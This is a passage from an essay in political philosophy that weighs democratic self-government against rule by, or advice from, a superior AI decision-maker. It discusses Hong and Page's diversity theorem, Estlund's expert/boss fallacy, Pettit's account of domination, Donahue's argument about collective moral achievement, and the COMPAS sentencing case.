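The same doubt applies to the crowd. The theorem covers unforeseen problems only if, for each inadequate solution, someone in the population can improve on it, and no one can certify this in advance either. A people whose experience served it well for two centuries might have nothing useful to contribute to a new kind of problem. Variety is a sensible precaution against the unknown, but a machine with thousands of methods has variety too. Ignorance about the future therefore favors neither the crowd nor the machine, or it favors whichever has done better so far.

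Uncertainty favours being able to change one's mind. If there were a 1% chance each year that the machine's judgement would become worse than the assembly's, the chance of this happening within 50 years would be about 40%. Citizens who could not remove the machine would then suffer indefinitely, rather than only until they noticed the problem. This is a reason to keep control over whoever decides, even if the assembly makes worse decisions than the machine in an ordinary year.

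Citizens might let the machine govern while they vote regularly on whether to keep it. Rost compares this to the Roman republic's dictatorship, which gave one man full authority in an emergency for at most six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. The arrangement worked because other Romans could enforce the expectation that a dictator would step down. People might be unable to make a machine step down, and they might also choose to give it more power. Rost points out that legislatures could hand over one area after another because the machine had done well in the last, and each transfer would be democratic. After a few decades, people might still have the right to take power back but lack the experience to govern.

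### The machine as an adviser

If a machine, ω, finds better answers than anyone else, an assembly could include it. In the model, an assembly advised by ω decides as well as ω alone, but only by taking ω's answers.

The assembly can do better than an imperfect machine alone if some member can improve on an answer where the machine gets stuck and the others recognise the improvement. The gain is at most ε. For the reasons φ₂ and α illustrated, the assembly should consult the machine before settling on a compromise and should also show it the rejected ideas.

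An assembly that keeps its independence for its own sake will usually do worse as a result. If an assembly that averages 0.80 alone has an adviser that averages 0.99, and ignores it in one case out of ten without any sign of which cases the adviser has got wrong, the assembly will average 0.971. To do better than the adviser, it would need to be good at telling when to disagree, and the experiments with people and AI suggest that this is hard.

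Courts have already had to decide how much weight to give a machine's advice. Rost discusses *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. Judges had to be warned of its limitations, and it could inform a sentence but not determine it. Rost thinks this division works when the program is only modestly better than the judges, because they can still form their own view. Later research found that COMPAS predicted no better than untrained volunteers with very little information, so in this case there may have been no difference in ability, and a judge risked little by overruling it. Overruling a program that was nearly always right would be much riskier, and after a few embarrassing mistakes most judges would probably stop doing it.

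*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) draws a similar conclusion about politics. Citizens normally accept an authority on conditions, such as being able to vote it out. The paper argues that if they believe a machine is superintelligent, nobody will seem qualified to resist its judgement, and they will defer to it blindly. It recommends using AI's account of what the public collectively thinks to help people understand themselves, and never treating that account as a binding decision.

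An assembly that always follows its machine adviser has given up power in all but name, but one that often rejects good advice will make worse decisions. The advisory role is easiest to defend where people can check the advice themselves, because they are then using their own judgement when they follow it. Where they can't check it, the assembly still formally passes the law, but the machine may in practice determine what the law is.

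Landemore wants AI to help citizens deliberate with each other. In *Fostering More Inclusive Democracy with AI* (2023), an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine *F&D*, she proposes using it to run discussions, translate, summarize and explain technical issues. Her main example is Pol.is, an online platform used in Taiwan where people state opinions and vote on each other's. It groups similar opinions and shows which proposals have wide support. She also describes an experiment by Meta in which 6,000 users from 32 countries discussed bullying in virtual worlds, with a simple AI assigning speaking times. At the time, she said there was no evidence that AI ran discussions better than people did, but that it would be much cheaper for including millions of people.

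This use of AI fits the theorem better than an AI ruler or adviser, because it deals with the problem of group size. An assembly of 500 will almost certainly miss an insight that only one person in a million has. A consultation with 12 million people, the number Landemore gives for Taiwan's platform, would include about a dozen who have it. They would be hard to notice, because a summary of the most common opinions will leave out a proposal that only twelve people made, and a map of consensus will show it as a dot at the edge. To get the benefit Hong and Page describe, the system would have to pick out rare proposals that improve on the current one, which again requires something that can recognise a better answer.

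### Authority without better decisions

A defender of democracy can also give up the claim that it makes better decisions. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) separates two kinds of reasons to prefer democracy to rule by those who know more. Instrumental reasons concern the consequences, for example that such rule would worsen inequality. Non-instrumental reasons would apply even if the consequences were good, for example that the rulers would be imposing their values on people or dominating them. The paper notes that defenders of democratic approaches to AI do not always make clear which kind they rely on, which matters here because a better machine weakens only the instrumental reasons.

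Estlund's best-known point belongs to the other kind. He uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that someone who knows better has a right to rule. A doctor may know what her neighbour should eat, but that doesn't give her the right to decide his meals. According to Vandamme, Estlund keeps an argument about the quality of democratic decisions and adds a requirement that political institutions be acceptable to all qualified points of view. Someone could reasonably doubt that the machine is wiser or that it has the right goals, and this doubt would count against its authority even if it were mistaken.

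Vandamme thinks this requirement may not exclude every form of epistocracy. Brennan has proposed a council whose members must pass an exam, and all citizens would have an equal vote on which competences it tests. Citizens could similarly choose a machine by voting on the standards it must meet. Those who voted against would still have their objections, as the losing side does in any election.

Thomas Mulligan makes a stronger version of this complaint, arguing that the objections Estlund and others raise against epistocracy are also fatal to democracy and every other plausible arrangement. A well-informed citizen might reasonably object to obeying a majority she considers ignorant. Estlund does not claim that democracy spares her this. He calls an account of how democratic arrangements could keep people from being ruled against their will a "Holy Grail" of democratic theory, and he doubts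 that anyone has found it.

Estlund's defenders can answer that rule by a machine requires citizens to accept the machine's superior judgement, while equal votes require an outvoted citizen to accept only that she counts for no more than others. Rule by a machine is still less insulting than rule by an educated class, because it places no citizen above another. So Estlund's point applies to the machine too, but with less force than it has against Plato's philosophers.

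The objection from domination still applies in full. In a tradition that Rost takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, people are unfree if someone has the power to interfere with them as he pleases, even if he never uses it, as with a slave who has a kind master. By this standard, a perfectly benevolent machine dominates people if they cannot effectively contest its decisions, and contesting them becomes harder the further the machine surpasses people. Rost anticipates the complaint that a machine ruler was bound to fail requirements drawn from democratic theory. He replies that applying the same requirements to central banks, emergency powers and sentencing software gives varied results. This shows that an institution can meet some of them. The reply won't persuade someone who cares only about results, because she never accepted the requirements.

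In *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, the philosopher Sean Donahue argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply when the ruler is an AI. One common objection to human epistocracy is that political knowledge is unevenly spread, so a test for voters would give more power to groups that already have advantages, and their interests might distort the result. This objection may not apply to an AI, which doesn't belong to any of those groups. It may have absorbed their biases from its training, but not if it is more likely to be right than any person or group, as Donahue's definition requires.

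Donahue's own objection is that no form of epistocracy gives a people adequate opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement. He means the people as a whole, since individuals could still be generous or brave under any government. A country that abolishes slavery after a long public struggle has achieved something as a country. If a machine had ordered abolition, the country would have the same law without the achievement. This objection does not weaken as the machine improves, and Donahue says it should guide the use of digital technology in politics however good the technology becomes at identifying correct decisions.

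The example also raises a difficulty for the view. If the machine would have ended slavery twenty years earlier, the enslaved had good reason to want it in charge, since without it they would remain enslaved for those years while the nation learned for itself that slavery was wrong. Collective achievement may be worth some mistakes, but it is hard to believe it is worth any amount of injustice to people who had no say. The argument is more convincing where the machine's decisions would be only slightly better, or where the people harmed by worse decisions are the ones who chose to govern themselves.

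Creating a benevolent machine and agreeing to be governed by it might itself be a great collective achievement, but it would belong to one generation. Donahue speaks of developing a record, which suggests that later generations need achievements of their own. By the same reasoning, the members of an assembly that adopts whatever its adviser proposes deserve about as much credit as a student who copies the right answers. On this view, citizens should do some of the moral work themselves even when the machine could do it better. In the earlier example, that independence lowered the assembly's performance by 0.019.

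Anyone who defends democracy on these grounds, but does not think them absolute, has to weigh them against the worse decisions that self-government produces. If the machine averages 0.99, an assembly that averages 0.95 falls short by only 0.04, but one that averages 0.60 falls short by 0.39, and the people harmed by its bad decisions can reasonably ask whether self-government is worth it. Cognitive diversity is still useful to this kind of defender because it can raise the assembly's score, which makes self-government easier to justify even if the assembly still does worse than the machine.
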